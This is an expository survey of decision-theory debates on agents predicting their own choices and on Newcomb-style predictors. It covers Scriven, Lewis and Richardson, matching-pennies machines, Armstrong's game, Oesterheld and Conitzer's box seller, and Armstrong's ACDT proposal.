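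Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, starts from the ordinary CDT formula, which weights each state's payoff by the state's probability. On his approach, the agent shouldn't rely on the formula until it has considered what its own leanings reveal about those probabilities. Once deliberation stops, the remaining acts are equally good, and the agent may pick any of them. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the defence of mixed decisions often depends on miscalculating expected payoffs, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

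In Skyrms's model, an undecided agent treats its eventual act as a matter of chance. Schwarz objects that this is implausible if somebody can predict how the indecision will end. At x = 0.5, the agent in Damascus calculates that either act gives it a 50% chance of survival. But if Death is right 90% of the time even about undecided people, only one in ten of them survives. The agent would really have a 50% chance if it tossed a coin that Death couldn't predict.

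### Whether the agent has probabilities for its own acts

All these models assume that the agent assigns a probability to each act while it is still deciding. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that it can do this, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines two of their arguments.

One argument assumes that having a probability means being willing to bet at the corresponding odds. If an agent pays $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, it presumably thinks rain is at least 60% likely. But suppose the ticket pays $10 if the agent takes one box. The agent can make the ticket pay, so it should buy if it thinks a gain of $4 is worth whatever it gives up by taking one box. The purchase then reflects the agent's preferences, not how likely it thought it was to take one box. Critics reply that this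 is a problem with using bets to measure belief, and that the agent could still have the belief.

The other argument is that probabilities for one's own acts are useless for choosing between them. The CDT formula contains probabilities for the states and payoffs for each act in each state, but no probabilities for acts. But the agent in Damascus used x to work out how likely Death was to be in Aleppo, so the argument seems weakest in problems with a predictor.

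Rabinowicz distinguishes a strong thesis, that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to its options, from a weak one, that it never assigns them a probability of 0 or 1. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* replies that even the weak thesis is too strong, and false. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects many of the main arguments on Levi's side and suggests several uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) responds that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he rejects and the best argument for it.

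Liu and Price defend Levi, among whose critics they list Ahmed and Joyce, by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. People asked whether they believe something usually consider whether it is true, without inspecting their own minds. Similarly, an agent asking itself what it is about to do normally answers by considering what to do. This describes ordinary choices well, but it doesn't show that an agent can't treat its past hesitation as evidence about a predictor.

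The dispute affects EDT as well. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of one-boxing. An agent that has no probability for one-boxing can't calculate R1 this way. It would have to take R1 and R2 directly from other people's records, as Neal's outside observer does, and then decide whether they apply to its own case.

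A CDT agent that accepts Levi's view can't start from x in Damascus, but it can still learn from its leanings. It could find out how often Death had expected people with a similar leaning to go to Aleppo, and use that frequency as its probability that Death is there. This treats its leaning as a symptom, like Susan's craving, rather than as a forecast of its own behaviour.

An agent that does predict itself can also test a predictor against its own forecasts. Suppose it wants to know whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or only forecasts whatever the agent itself considers most likely. If the agent was already 95% sure of each choice, 20 correct forecasts multiply the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by only about 2.3. If it was evenly divided between two options each time, the same 20 forecasts multiply the odds by about 860,000. Levi's view allows this test as long as the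 agent writes down its forecasts before it starts to deliberate.

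## When the agent's reasoning decides whether it can be predicted

An agent that can forecast its own choice might also be able to work out the predictor's forecast and do the opposite. Whether it succeeds depends on what each knows and how much each can calculate. A predictor's accuracy can therefore depend on which agent it faces, and its record with other people may be a poor guide to how well it predicts this agent.

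### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a person he calls a contrapredictive, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake in the choice. He thinks such people are common in cards, business, love and war. (The agent in Damascus, who wants to be wherever Death doesn't expect it, has the same aim.)

With two options, a contrapredictive can toss a coin and make the predictor wrong half the time. Scriven argues that working out the forecast is better still:

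1. The predictor infers the choice from some body of information.
2. The agent has the same information, knows that the predictor is using it, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing.
3. Suppose the information implies that the agent will choose A.
4. The agent works this out too, and chooses B.
5. So the information either contained a mistake or never implied a forecast at all.

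Announcing a forecast can make it fail. A psychologist can usually avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven concludes that no sound forecast exists in this case, even a secret one. Learning more about the agent doesn't help the predictor for long, because the agent can learn the same things.

Some critics said Scriven had assumed what he needed to prove, that a person can always do the opposite of what someone expects. He answered with an experiment. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that he has never defied such a forecast. This is good evidence that he can disobey a forecast he hears, which few people doubted, but it doesn't show that he could work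 out a forecast nobody had told him.

Two of Scriven's side remarks are useful to an agent learning from a predictor's record. He imagines a mysterious device that predicts people correctly throughout a trial period. Once the trial has shown that the device is reliable, an agent that can obtain its readings knows the forecast and can defy it. Scriven writes, "The instrument, because it works, now must fail." He also advises a predictor with secret information about an opponent not to use it until the stakes are very large, because the opponent will change its methods after the first defeat. An agent that tests a predictor with small bets may therefore see a record no better than chance, even if the predictor is highly skilled.

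### Lewis and Richardson's reply

A year later, Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the agent (whom they call the avoider) can both finish their calculations when they face each other. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. To forecast the avoider, the predictor may have to follow the avoider's reasoning, which includes an attempt to reproduce the predictor's calculation.

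Suppose the predictor and the avoider can each finish only by doing at least one more step than the other. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps, the avoider needs 1,001, and a predictor would need 1,002 to finish against that avoider. They can't both finish, whatever their limits are. If the predictor finishes, its forecast is right, and otherwise it has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough" has two meanings. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict it, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to defeat it. Neither claim implies that a single avoider could defeat every predictor, just as there is no largest number even though every number has a larger one.

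Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider can calculate for as long as it needs to. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same. If either the avoider or the predictor ever finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the hidden premise true. The premise is therefore false only if both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

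They say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and they treat the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it, but they don't prove that it is false. There is a stronger reply when the predictor and the avoider are computer programs without random steps. If the predictor is always correct when it finishes, and the avoider always does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, then they can't both finish, because the forecast would be both right and wrong.

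Their reply also shows how a past record can mislead. Suppose a predictor can follow ten minutes of a person's reasoning. It is right about 99% of people who decide within ten minutes, and about half of those who take longer. If 95% of people decide in time, its accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9655

An agent that intends to think for an hour should expect the predictor to be right 50% of the time, not 97%. If the record includes how long people took to decide, the agent can learn this by calculating the predictor's accuracy separately for the slow deciders.

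### The diagonal argument

An agent can defeat any fixed method of predicting a series of its choices by doing the opposite of each prediction, which is an example of a diagonal argument in mathematics. The agent gets the method's prediction for its first choice and does the other thing. It then gives the method that choice as input and repeats the process for the next one, so the method is wrong every time. If a computer can run the method, a slightly longer program can produce the series that defeats it, so the agent doesn't need randomness.

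*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) takes this argument as one of its starting points for studying methods that predict endless series of zeros and ones. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who added that someone can always build another machine that learns everything the first one could and also the series that defeated it, so there is no best predicting machine. Belot also shows that for any method, the series on which it eventually stops making mistakes could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the series on which it never stops are too many to number. These results cover every possible series, and they are weak evidence about how predictable people are, since people rarely build their choices around a method they have never seen.

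In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns the forecast before choosing could follow any of four simple rules:

| Agent's rule | Payoff if the forecast is one-boxing | Payoff if the forecast is two-boxing | Forecasts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | One-boxing |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Do what the forecast says | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Either |
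| Do the opposite | $1,001,000 | $0 | Neither |

Neal points out the last two cases when he discusses a version of the problem with both boxes transparent. Any predictor, even one that tosses a coin, will be right every time about an agent that does what the forecast says and wrong every time about an agent that does the opposite. Neither result is evidence of how accurately the predictor would forecast anyone else's choices.

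The agent can't use either of these rules if it can't work out the forecast. It might not know what information the predictor has. The predictor might also toss a coin for some of its forecasts, as Neal's category predictor does to make its two accuracies equal, and the agent can't reproduce a toss it hasn't seen. If the agent guesses the forecast correctly with probability h and does the opposite of its guess, the predictor is right with probability 1 − h. When h is 0.5, the agent avoids prediction no better than it would by tossing a coin to choose its action. Scriven accepts that trying to avoid prediction can even backfire, because the agent may overestimate what a poorly informed predictor knows, and the predictor may then be right by luck.

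### Choosing at random

Flipping a coin is a more dependable defence against prediction because it works without any knowledge of the predictor. But randomizing can also mean that the agent's confidence in the forecast no longer matches the predictor's accuracy.

In Neal's example of people whose devices pick one box with probability 0.8 or 0.2, the predictor is right 80% of the time, but an agent that has settled on 0.8 knows that the forecast will be right if its device picks one box and wrong if it picks two. Before the device runs, the agent's probability that the forecast is right is

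1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8

This is the same as the predictor's accuracy, so Neal suggests a weaker condition for agents who randomize. Their overall confidence in the forecast should equal R, but their confidence given each choice can differ from R.

Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for anyone whose probability p of taking one box is above 0.5. An agent with such a p always finds the million and expects

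1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

The agent's expected payoff is $1,000,200 when p is 0.8 and almost $1,000,500 when p is just above 0.5. So the agent does best by being as hard to predict as it can while still getting a full box. The predictor is then right only about half the time, even though it knows the agent's policy exactly.

Under Nozick's rule, the Being leaves the opaque box empty when it expects the agent to randomize, which limits that agent to at most $1,000. The rule works only if the Being can tell who will randomize, which is easier when an agent flips a coin than when it privately consults a phone number.

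Neal also mentions a variant from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability p that the agent will take one box. The agent's expected payoff is then

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

EDT recommends a p of 1, and CDT recommends a p of 0 because it treats the chance of a full box as fixed. If the agent's device and the predictor's are independent, the forecast is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8 and 0.5 when p is 0.5.

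An agent would find it hard to tell which of these two predictors it was facing, because it sees only one choice and one box each time. If it always uses a p of 0.8, the first predictor fills the box every time and Aaronson's fills it 80% of the time. Ten full boxes in a row would multiply the odds in favour of the first predictor by about 9.3, and a single empty box would rule that predictor out. But an agent that always takes one box would never learn which predictor it was facing, because either one would fill the box every time.

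### An accuracy that stays true when people hear it

An agent's beliefs about a predictor's accuracy may also change how predictable the agent is. If people hear that a predictor is right 90% of the time, they may choose differently than if they hear 60%, and their choices determine how accurate the predictor can be. A truthful figure must therefore remain correct after people have heard it, which makes it a fixed point in the mathematical sense.

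Neal's plan for building a Newcomb predictor includes a way to search for an accuracy that the predictor can both claim and achieve. The predictor begins by deceiving an initial group, telling them that its accuracy is R. After seeing how they choose, it works out whether it could have achieved R. If not, it recruits a new group, tells them a lower figure and tries again.

Let f(R) be the highest accuracy the predictor could reach, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, with people who believe its accuracy is R. Suppose f(R) = 0.4 + 0.4R. The predictor could then reach an accuracy of 0.76 with people who hear 0.9, and 0.704 with people who hear 0.76. Continuing the search gives figures that approach 2/3, which the predictor can truthfully announce as its accuracy.

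The predictor could also truthfully announce a lower accuracy by making some mistakes on purpose. People who hear 0.6 are predictable with accuracy 0.64, and the predictor can lower this to 0.6 by choosing its prediction with a coin toss for about 29% of them. So it can truthfully announce any accuracy from 0.5 to 2/3.

Neal describes a less fortunate case. People told that the predictor is 0.7 accurate can be predicted with accuracy at most 0.65, people told 0.65 can be predicted with accuracy at most 0.6, and so on, until 0.5 is the only figure that stays true once people hear it. The predictor can always achieve that accuracy by tossing a coin for each person. But at 0.5, EDT and CDT no longer conflict, because both recommend taking two boxes.

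He considers it an empirical question whether real people behave like this, but he doubts that they do. People who think the predictor is less accurate may take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason for them to become harder to predict. Shafir and Tversky gave their subjects accuracy figures well above the roughly 70% that a rule fitted afterwards achieved. A follow-up experiment could tell new subjects that the predictor is 70% accurate and test whether a rule could still reach that accuracy.

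A similar problem arises with published election forecasts, except that tossing a coin isn't an option. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a figure that comes exactly true by allowing for how voters will react to it. Scriven objects that this can fail if the reaction is sudden. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them only want to show support and don't want him to win. If the poll predicts a win, these voters, who make up 5% of the electorate, switch to the other side. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 47%, and any other forecast leads to a vote of 52%, so no published figure can be right. If only 1% would switch, the pollster could publish 51% and be right.

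This also exposes a gap in another of Scriven's claims. He says an avoider can defeat a forecast of how often it will do something, as well as a forecast of a single choice. If the predictor forecasts that the avoider will choose A r% of the time, the avoider chooses A (100 − r)% of the time. But if the forecast is 50%, the avoider does what the predictor expected. To escape, it would need a special rule for forecasts of 50%, such as always choosing A, and its behaviour would have to jump at 50%, like that of Scriven's voters.

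A learning agent should therefore find out what earlier participants believed about the predictor. Under the formula above, a record from people who had heard that its accuracy was 0.9 would show an accuracy of 0.76. If the agent and others like it then heard the figure 0.76 and reacted according to the formula, the predictor's accuracy with them would be at most 0.704.

### Machines that play matching pennies

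Engineers have been testing predictors against people since the 1950s, mostly in the game matching pennies. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A machine that tries to match is predicting its opponent's choice, so its share of wins is its accuracy. If the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the machine can expect to be right only half the time.

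At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger built SEER, a machine made from electrical relays that played matching pennies. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* that SEER distinguished eight situations, defined by whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing would have won. The count stopped at three in either direction, so old plays soon stopped affecting it. If SEER had won both of the last two times it was in that situation, it followed the count. If it had won once, it followed the count with probability 3/4, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

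SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or about 53.3%, according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game*. That may not sound impressive, but it is about 6.5 standard deviations more than a coin would be expected to win. A Newcomb predictor with this accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers would also easily pass the 0.5005 that EDT requires. (Of course, people may choose between boxes of money in a different way from how they choose between heads and tails.)

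Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It based its prediction on what its opponent had done the last two times the same kind of situation arose. If the opponent had repeated its previous choice both times, or changed it both times, the machine predicted the same again. Otherwise it chose at random. When the engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

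Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software. Over ten games, Shannon's machine won an average of 55.8 of the first 100 plays. SEER was ahead in three of the games after 50 plays but in none after 100. So SEER, which had predicted people correctly 53% of the time, predicted Shannon's machine correctly only about 44% of the time. A newer program that searches for longer patterns beat both machines, winning an average of about 113 of every 200 plays.

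SEER's random choices limit how badly any opponent can beat it. Suppose an opponent could reproduce everything SEER did except its random choices, including how it acted when a count was at zero. That opponent would win every time SEER was certain to follow its count, and three times in four when SEER followed it with probability 3/4. But each loss would move SEER closer to choosing at random, so in the long run it would still win about a third of the plays.

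Tian and colleagues designed a program that models how far ahead its opponent is thinking. A level 0 player expects the other player to repeat its last choice. A level 1 player chooses the best reply to a level 0 opponent, a level 2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Thinking two levels further always reverses a player's choice, and thinking four levels further restores it, so the program needs to consider only four cases. It assumes that people change levels after winning or losing, and uses Bayes' rule to learn how often each person does so.

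The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. This doesn't show what share of plays it predicted correctly, but it suggests that second-guessing a predictor is a poor defence if the predictor can learn how a person second-guesses. The volunteers could have expected to draw if they had tossed a coin for every play, but people find it hard to make random choices in their heads.

### A predictor that reads brain signals

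*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) describes a game people played against a computer that tried to detect their intention to move. After a green light came on, subjects waited about two seconds and could then press a button with their foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. In the first phase, the red light came on at random times while the researchers recorded the subjects' brain activity with EEG. The researchers used these recordings to train a program to detect the readiness potential, a change in brain activity that precedes voluntary movement. In the second phase, the program turned on the red light when it detected a readiness potential.

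The subjects could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If the light came on later, they couldn't stop themselves. A review of this work, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, adds that the point of no return probably varies from one attempt to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single attempt whether it has passed.

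These people were in an easier position than Scriven's contrapredictive, because the red light showed them the forecast and they only needed enough time to act on it. The program's task was also narrower than a Newcomb predictor's. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out, the program was imperfect and predicted only whether and when a person would move, not which of several things they would do. The experiment is evidence that people can defy a forecast they see in time, but not that they can defeat one that stays hidden until they have chosen.

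### Agent Simulates Predictor

In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can calculate faster than the predictor, and this costs it almost a million dollars. The agent knows the predictor's program and has time to run it. The predictor knows the agent's program but can't run it in full, so it looks for a way to predict the agent's choice with less computation.

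The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, whatever the forecast was. The predictor can work this out without a full simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An EDT agent too slow to find out the forecast might have taken one box and received $1 million.

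Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, and Abram Demski have debated whether an agent could learn its way out of this problem. The simplest case is a predictor that expects the agent to do whatever it did in the previous round. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000 now but puts $1,000,000 in the next box. If a dollar in the next round is worth d dollars to the agent now, one-boxing is better when

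d × 1,000,000 > 1,000

so d must be above 0.001. An agent that cares even less than that about the next round would take both boxes. Kosoy thinks this is the right choice for such an agent, because it really does prefer a small gain now to a large one later. Demski agrees if the predictor's first forecast is fixed or random.

But he thinks impatience doesn't justify two-boxing if the predictor is likely to be right in the first round, which could happen if it had time to study the agent's program and had learned from similar cases. A one-boxer would then find the million in the first round, so a two-boxer would do worse even if it cared only about that round.

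Demski also considers a series with a known last round. The agent has no future reward to protect in that round, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this. Taking one box in the second-to-last round then can't get the million put in the last round's box, so the agent takes both boxes in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agent could lose the million in many rounds.

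Kosoy asks how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. It would have to learn this, for example by meeting many different predictors. But an agent with that experience would also have learned that one-boxing leads to a full box, even with a new predictor, so it would take one box. She also questions whether a predictor much weaker than the agent could be so reliable, since the agent could calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answers that the agent could do this but has no reason to, because it wants the money and gains nothing by being unpredictable.

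Kosoy's question is the right one for an agent that has to learn. Nobody can tell such an agent at the start that the predictor is accurate, so it needs varied experience to find out. If it always took both boxes, it would see only empty boxes, which would fit both an excellent predictor and one that never fills a box. It also has to be patient enough to spend some early rounds learning. Kosoy is therefore mainly interested in how agents behave as they come to value future rewards almost as much as present ones.

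Demski suggests that an agent could make itself predictable by deciding early, since even a slow predictor may be able to follow the first few steps of its deliberation. The agent could learn to do this by practising on smaller problems of the same kind, trying only to get the best result in each one. It might notice that deciding early leads to better results when something is trying to predict it. But it might notice this only after it has thought for longer than the predictor can follow, and then two-boxing may be the best it can do.

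Kosoy sketches a way for the agent to learn this from repeated play. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random numbers it will use, and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor can afford to run too. Otherwise the predictor might, for instance, assume that the agent will take both boxes, and leave the opaque box empty. The agent can then learn the following rule:

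if I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full

The rule guarantees a million in every round in which the agent follows it, but doesn't specify what happens if the agent does anything else. Kosoy assumes the agent can't exploit the predictor by getting a full box and then taking both. A million is then the most the agent can expect, so it should settle on one-boxing.

To learn the rule, the agent must consider that its own calculations may affect what it finds in the box. Many learning methods account only for the effects of actions. An agent using one of these would see one-boxing sometimes bring a million and sometimes nothing, and might attribute the difference to chance, when it depended on how long the agent had been thinking. An agent that had learned the rule would refuse to run the predictor's program if it required too much computation for the predictor to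 follow, even if running it took the agent no effort.

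## Causal reasoners who never learn that they are predicted

An agent can lose to a predictor a thousand times and still choose as if the next prediction were unrelated to its choice. In 2020, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a game in which causal decision theory (CDT) leads to this behavior. The agent learns from every loss, but CDT holds the prediction fixed whenever the agent compares its options, so what it learns never gives it a reason to stop playing.

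### Armstrong's game

In each round, the agent says "zero", says "one", or leaves. A predictor with a good model of the agent forecasts which word the agent will say, without using the answer. If the forecast matches the agent's word, the agent loses 1 and plays another round. If they differ, the agent gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no gain or loss.

Let p be the agent's probability that the forecast is "zero". A CDT agent holds p fixed, so it values the next round as follows:

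saying "one": 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

saying "zero": 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

The two values always add up to 2, so the better one is at least 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the agent plays. (If it looked further ahead and thought its chances were even in every round, it would value the game at 2, because it would expect to lose one round on average before winning.)

If the predictor is perfect, the agent loses every round and finds out what the forecast was, so it can learn how often the predictor forecasts each word. Suppose it starts with one imaginary forecast of each word and says "zero" when the counts are equal. It says "zero" and loses, so it thinks "zero" is the more likely forecast. It then says "one" and loses again, which makes the counts equal. After 1,000 losses it has seen 500 forecasts of each word and still expects to gain 1 from the next round. Noticing that the forecasts alternate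 wouldn't help, because the agent would then say the opposite of the forecast it expected, and a predictor that could follow its reasoning would forecast that too.

The record contains strong evidence that the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent always says the word it considers less likely to be the forecast, so it gives each actual forecast a probability of at most 1/2. After 20 losses, it has seen a sequence of forecasts to which it assigned a probability of less than one in a million. Anyone watching would conclude that the predictor can predict the agent. The agent can draw the same conclusion about other players, because their choices are ordinary facts about the world. It may even believe that the predictor predicts all of them perfectly.

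An EDT agent instead uses the probability *a* that the forecast matches whatever the agent says. Its expected gain from the next round is 3 − 4*a*, so it leaves if *a* is above 0.75. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that never leaves will lose an average of 99 rounds before it wins one, which pays 3.

### A seller who predicts her customers

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar problem with a single choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she can't predict.

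Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money only if the seller was wrong. The buyer's average result is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A CDT buyer calculates differently. Let n be its probability that the seller predicted no purchase. Both boxes are full in that case, and exactly one is full otherwise, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to 1 + n. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more, and that box seems to be worth at least

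0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So the buyer pays for a box, then immediately agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

This buyer knew the seller's accuracy from the start. Armstrong says his CDT agent can't learn that the predictor predicts it well, but learning this wouldn't be enough to save the agent. CDT uses the probability that a box is full without conditioning on the buyer's choice, and the 75% accuracy affects that probability only through what the buyer expects itself to choose.

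The seller can also profit with much less accurate predictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if her accuracy is 1/2 + e, she can make money by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e). SEER achieved 53.3% accuracy against people playing matching pennies, which would make the upper limit about $2.14. If she used $2.10, a CDT buyer would expect to gain at least five cents but would lose about two cents on average.

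In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer accepts because it knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if it can, and it expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. On Monday, CDT lets the buyer treat Tuesday's choice like any other uncertain event and use what it knows about the seller to evaluate it, which CDT does not allow when the buyer makes the choice. The buyer pays $0.20, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

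### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Some defenders of CDT say that these agents have the wrong causal model, not the wrong decision rule. A decision theory recommends an act given a model of the world, and building that model is a separate job. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous correspondent similarly suggests that people's decision theories aren't wrong, but that people are "unable to correctly formalize problems in which there are high-performance predictors". The proposed remedy is the same as FDT's.

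This reply has some force if the agent has wrongly ruled out a physical influence. Suppose a CDT agent in Armstrong's game assigns probability 1 in 10,000 to the predictor cheating by changing its forecast after hearing the answer. Each loss doubles the odds of cheating, as correct calls of coin tosses did, and the agent leaves after fourteen losses. But if nobody is cheating, a correct model of physical influences has no arrow from the choice to the forecast. The buyer's model is correct in this sense, and the buyer still loses money. Switching to FDT would make the buyer refuse both boxes, but it would also make the buyer one-box in Newcomb's problem, which most defenders of CDT don't want.

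Randomizing is a better defence when it is available. If Armstrong's agent tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee, it actually gains an average of 1 per round. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin. It is willing to only when "zero" and "one" look equally good, and it may break the tie alphabetically instead. A deterministic program has no internal source of randomness, and a seller with its source code can predict it exactly.

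Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin and empties both boxes if it does. Tossing a coin now causes a loss, so a CDT buyer chooses a box deliberately and loses $0.25 on average, as before. If the seller instead leaves the boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss, the buyer might refuse to buy because it suspects that she has predicted one. The buyer would then avoid the loss, but only because of what it happened to believe about her prediction.

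Requiring a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best after the agent has decided on it, doesn't help the buyer either. If it has decided on either box, the other looks better. If it has decided to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and it would rather buy one. Tossing a fair coin to choose a box is ratifiable if the seller can't predict how it lands, but not if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a coin toss.

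Gradual deliberation fails in Armstrong's game for a related reason. The agent's probability of saying "zero" settles at 1/2, where both words look worth 1, so it still plays. If the predictor knows how the agent will break the tie, the agent loses. In the conversation that MIRI published, the correspondent suggests that CDT might return an error or cycle through beliefs forever in Death in Damascus, because the problem violates one of CDT's assumptions. An agent that cycled in Armstrong's game would still have no reason to leave, since one of the two words looks worth at least 1 at every point in the cycle.

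Another reply is that the agent changes as it loses, so a predictor that modelled it at the start will get worse. This is a reasonable doubt about a predictor that studied the agent only once, but a weaker one about a predictor that knows how the agent learns and can work out how each loss will change it. Even if the predictor does get worse, the agent may lose many times first. If the predictor is right with probability 0.99 in the first round, 0.98 in the second, and so on, the agent loses about 11 rounds on average before it first gains 3. The reply also doesn't apply to the buyer, who chooses only once.

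Two other changes to CDT work better. One is to make the agent risk-averse. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses a closely related problem with a safe option, and argues that CDT recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a risk-neutral buyer. A buyer that thought its chances were even and counted each dollar lost as more than two dollars gained would refuse their boxes. But a seller who was right 99% of the time could put $90 in a box and still make a profit, and a buyer would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse what looked like an even chance of gaining $89 or losing $1.

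The other change, which Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, is to give the buyer several probability distributions and have it judge each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. One distribution might make the first box probably empty and another might make the second box probably empty, so the buyer buys neither. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so this change is attractive for someone who wants to keep two-boxing. But the buyer avoids the loss through caution, and it still treats the prediction as independent of its choice.

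### Learning which causal graph fits

Armstrong proposed his own repair in *ACDT*, short for "(a)causal decision theory". The theory uses causal graphs, in which points represent variables and arrows run from causes to effects. When a CDT agent considers an act, it removes every arrow that leads into its decision and keeps those that lead out. An ACDT agent does the same, but it also considers graphs with extra arrows from its decision to any other variable, including the forecast. It judges from experience which graph fits best, then chooses the act with the best effects according to that graph.

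In Armstrong's game, the agent needs to compare only two graphs. One has an arrow from the agent's choice to the forecast, and the forecast matches the choice 99% of the time. The other has no arrow, and the forecast matches half the time. Suppose the agent initially gives the graph with the arrow a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each loss then multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98.

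If q is the agent's probability for the arrow, it expects a match with probability

0.99q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.49q

The next round is worth less than leaving when this is above 0.75, which means q must be above about 0.51.

| Losses so far | Probability of the arrow | Value of the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.06 |
| 11 | 65% | −0.27 |

An agent that values only the next round therefore leaves after 11 losses. One that looks further ahead leaves at the same point, because each additional loss would make the following round look worse.

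The prior determines how much the agent loses before it leaves. An agent with a prior of 1 in a million would lose 21 times first, and one with a prior above 0.51 would leave without playing. A CDT agent is like an ACDT agent that gives the arrow a prior of zero, so no number of losses can raise it.

The agent could avoid some of these losses by watching other people play. But an ACDT agent doesn't start out assuming that what happens to others is evidence about its own graph, so it has to learn this too. Armstrong suggests giving it a more helpful prior. Its designers could ask what evidence would convince them that an accurate predictor existed, and then make the agent favour the arrow when it sees that evidence.

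In Newcomb's problem, an ACDT agent takes one box after trying both options a few times and finding that the opaque box's contents vary with its choice.

### What the learned arrow means

Armstrong takes no position on what the extra arrows are. They might run backward in time or reflect something more complicated, such as a predictor with a model of the agent. He argues that people learned about causation from experience and would understand it differently if they often met predictors like these.

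The arrow from the choice to the forecast describes a regularity that the agent can use, even if the choice has no physical influence on the forecast. The agent's way of making decisions existed before the forecast and produced both the forecast (through the predictor's model) and the choice. A complete physical graph would have arrows from this earlier cause to both. ACDT replaces those arrows with a single one from the choice to the forecast, which leads to the right decision as long as the agent keeps choosing in the way the predictor modelled.

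The arrow can disappear if the agent starts choosing its word by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, because only half the forecasts would then match. This is a problem because randomizing is the standard way to test whether one thing causes another. The agent could correctly conclude from its coin tosses that the word it says has no physical effect on the forecast, but it would be wrong to conclude that it could safely go back to choosing by deliberation.

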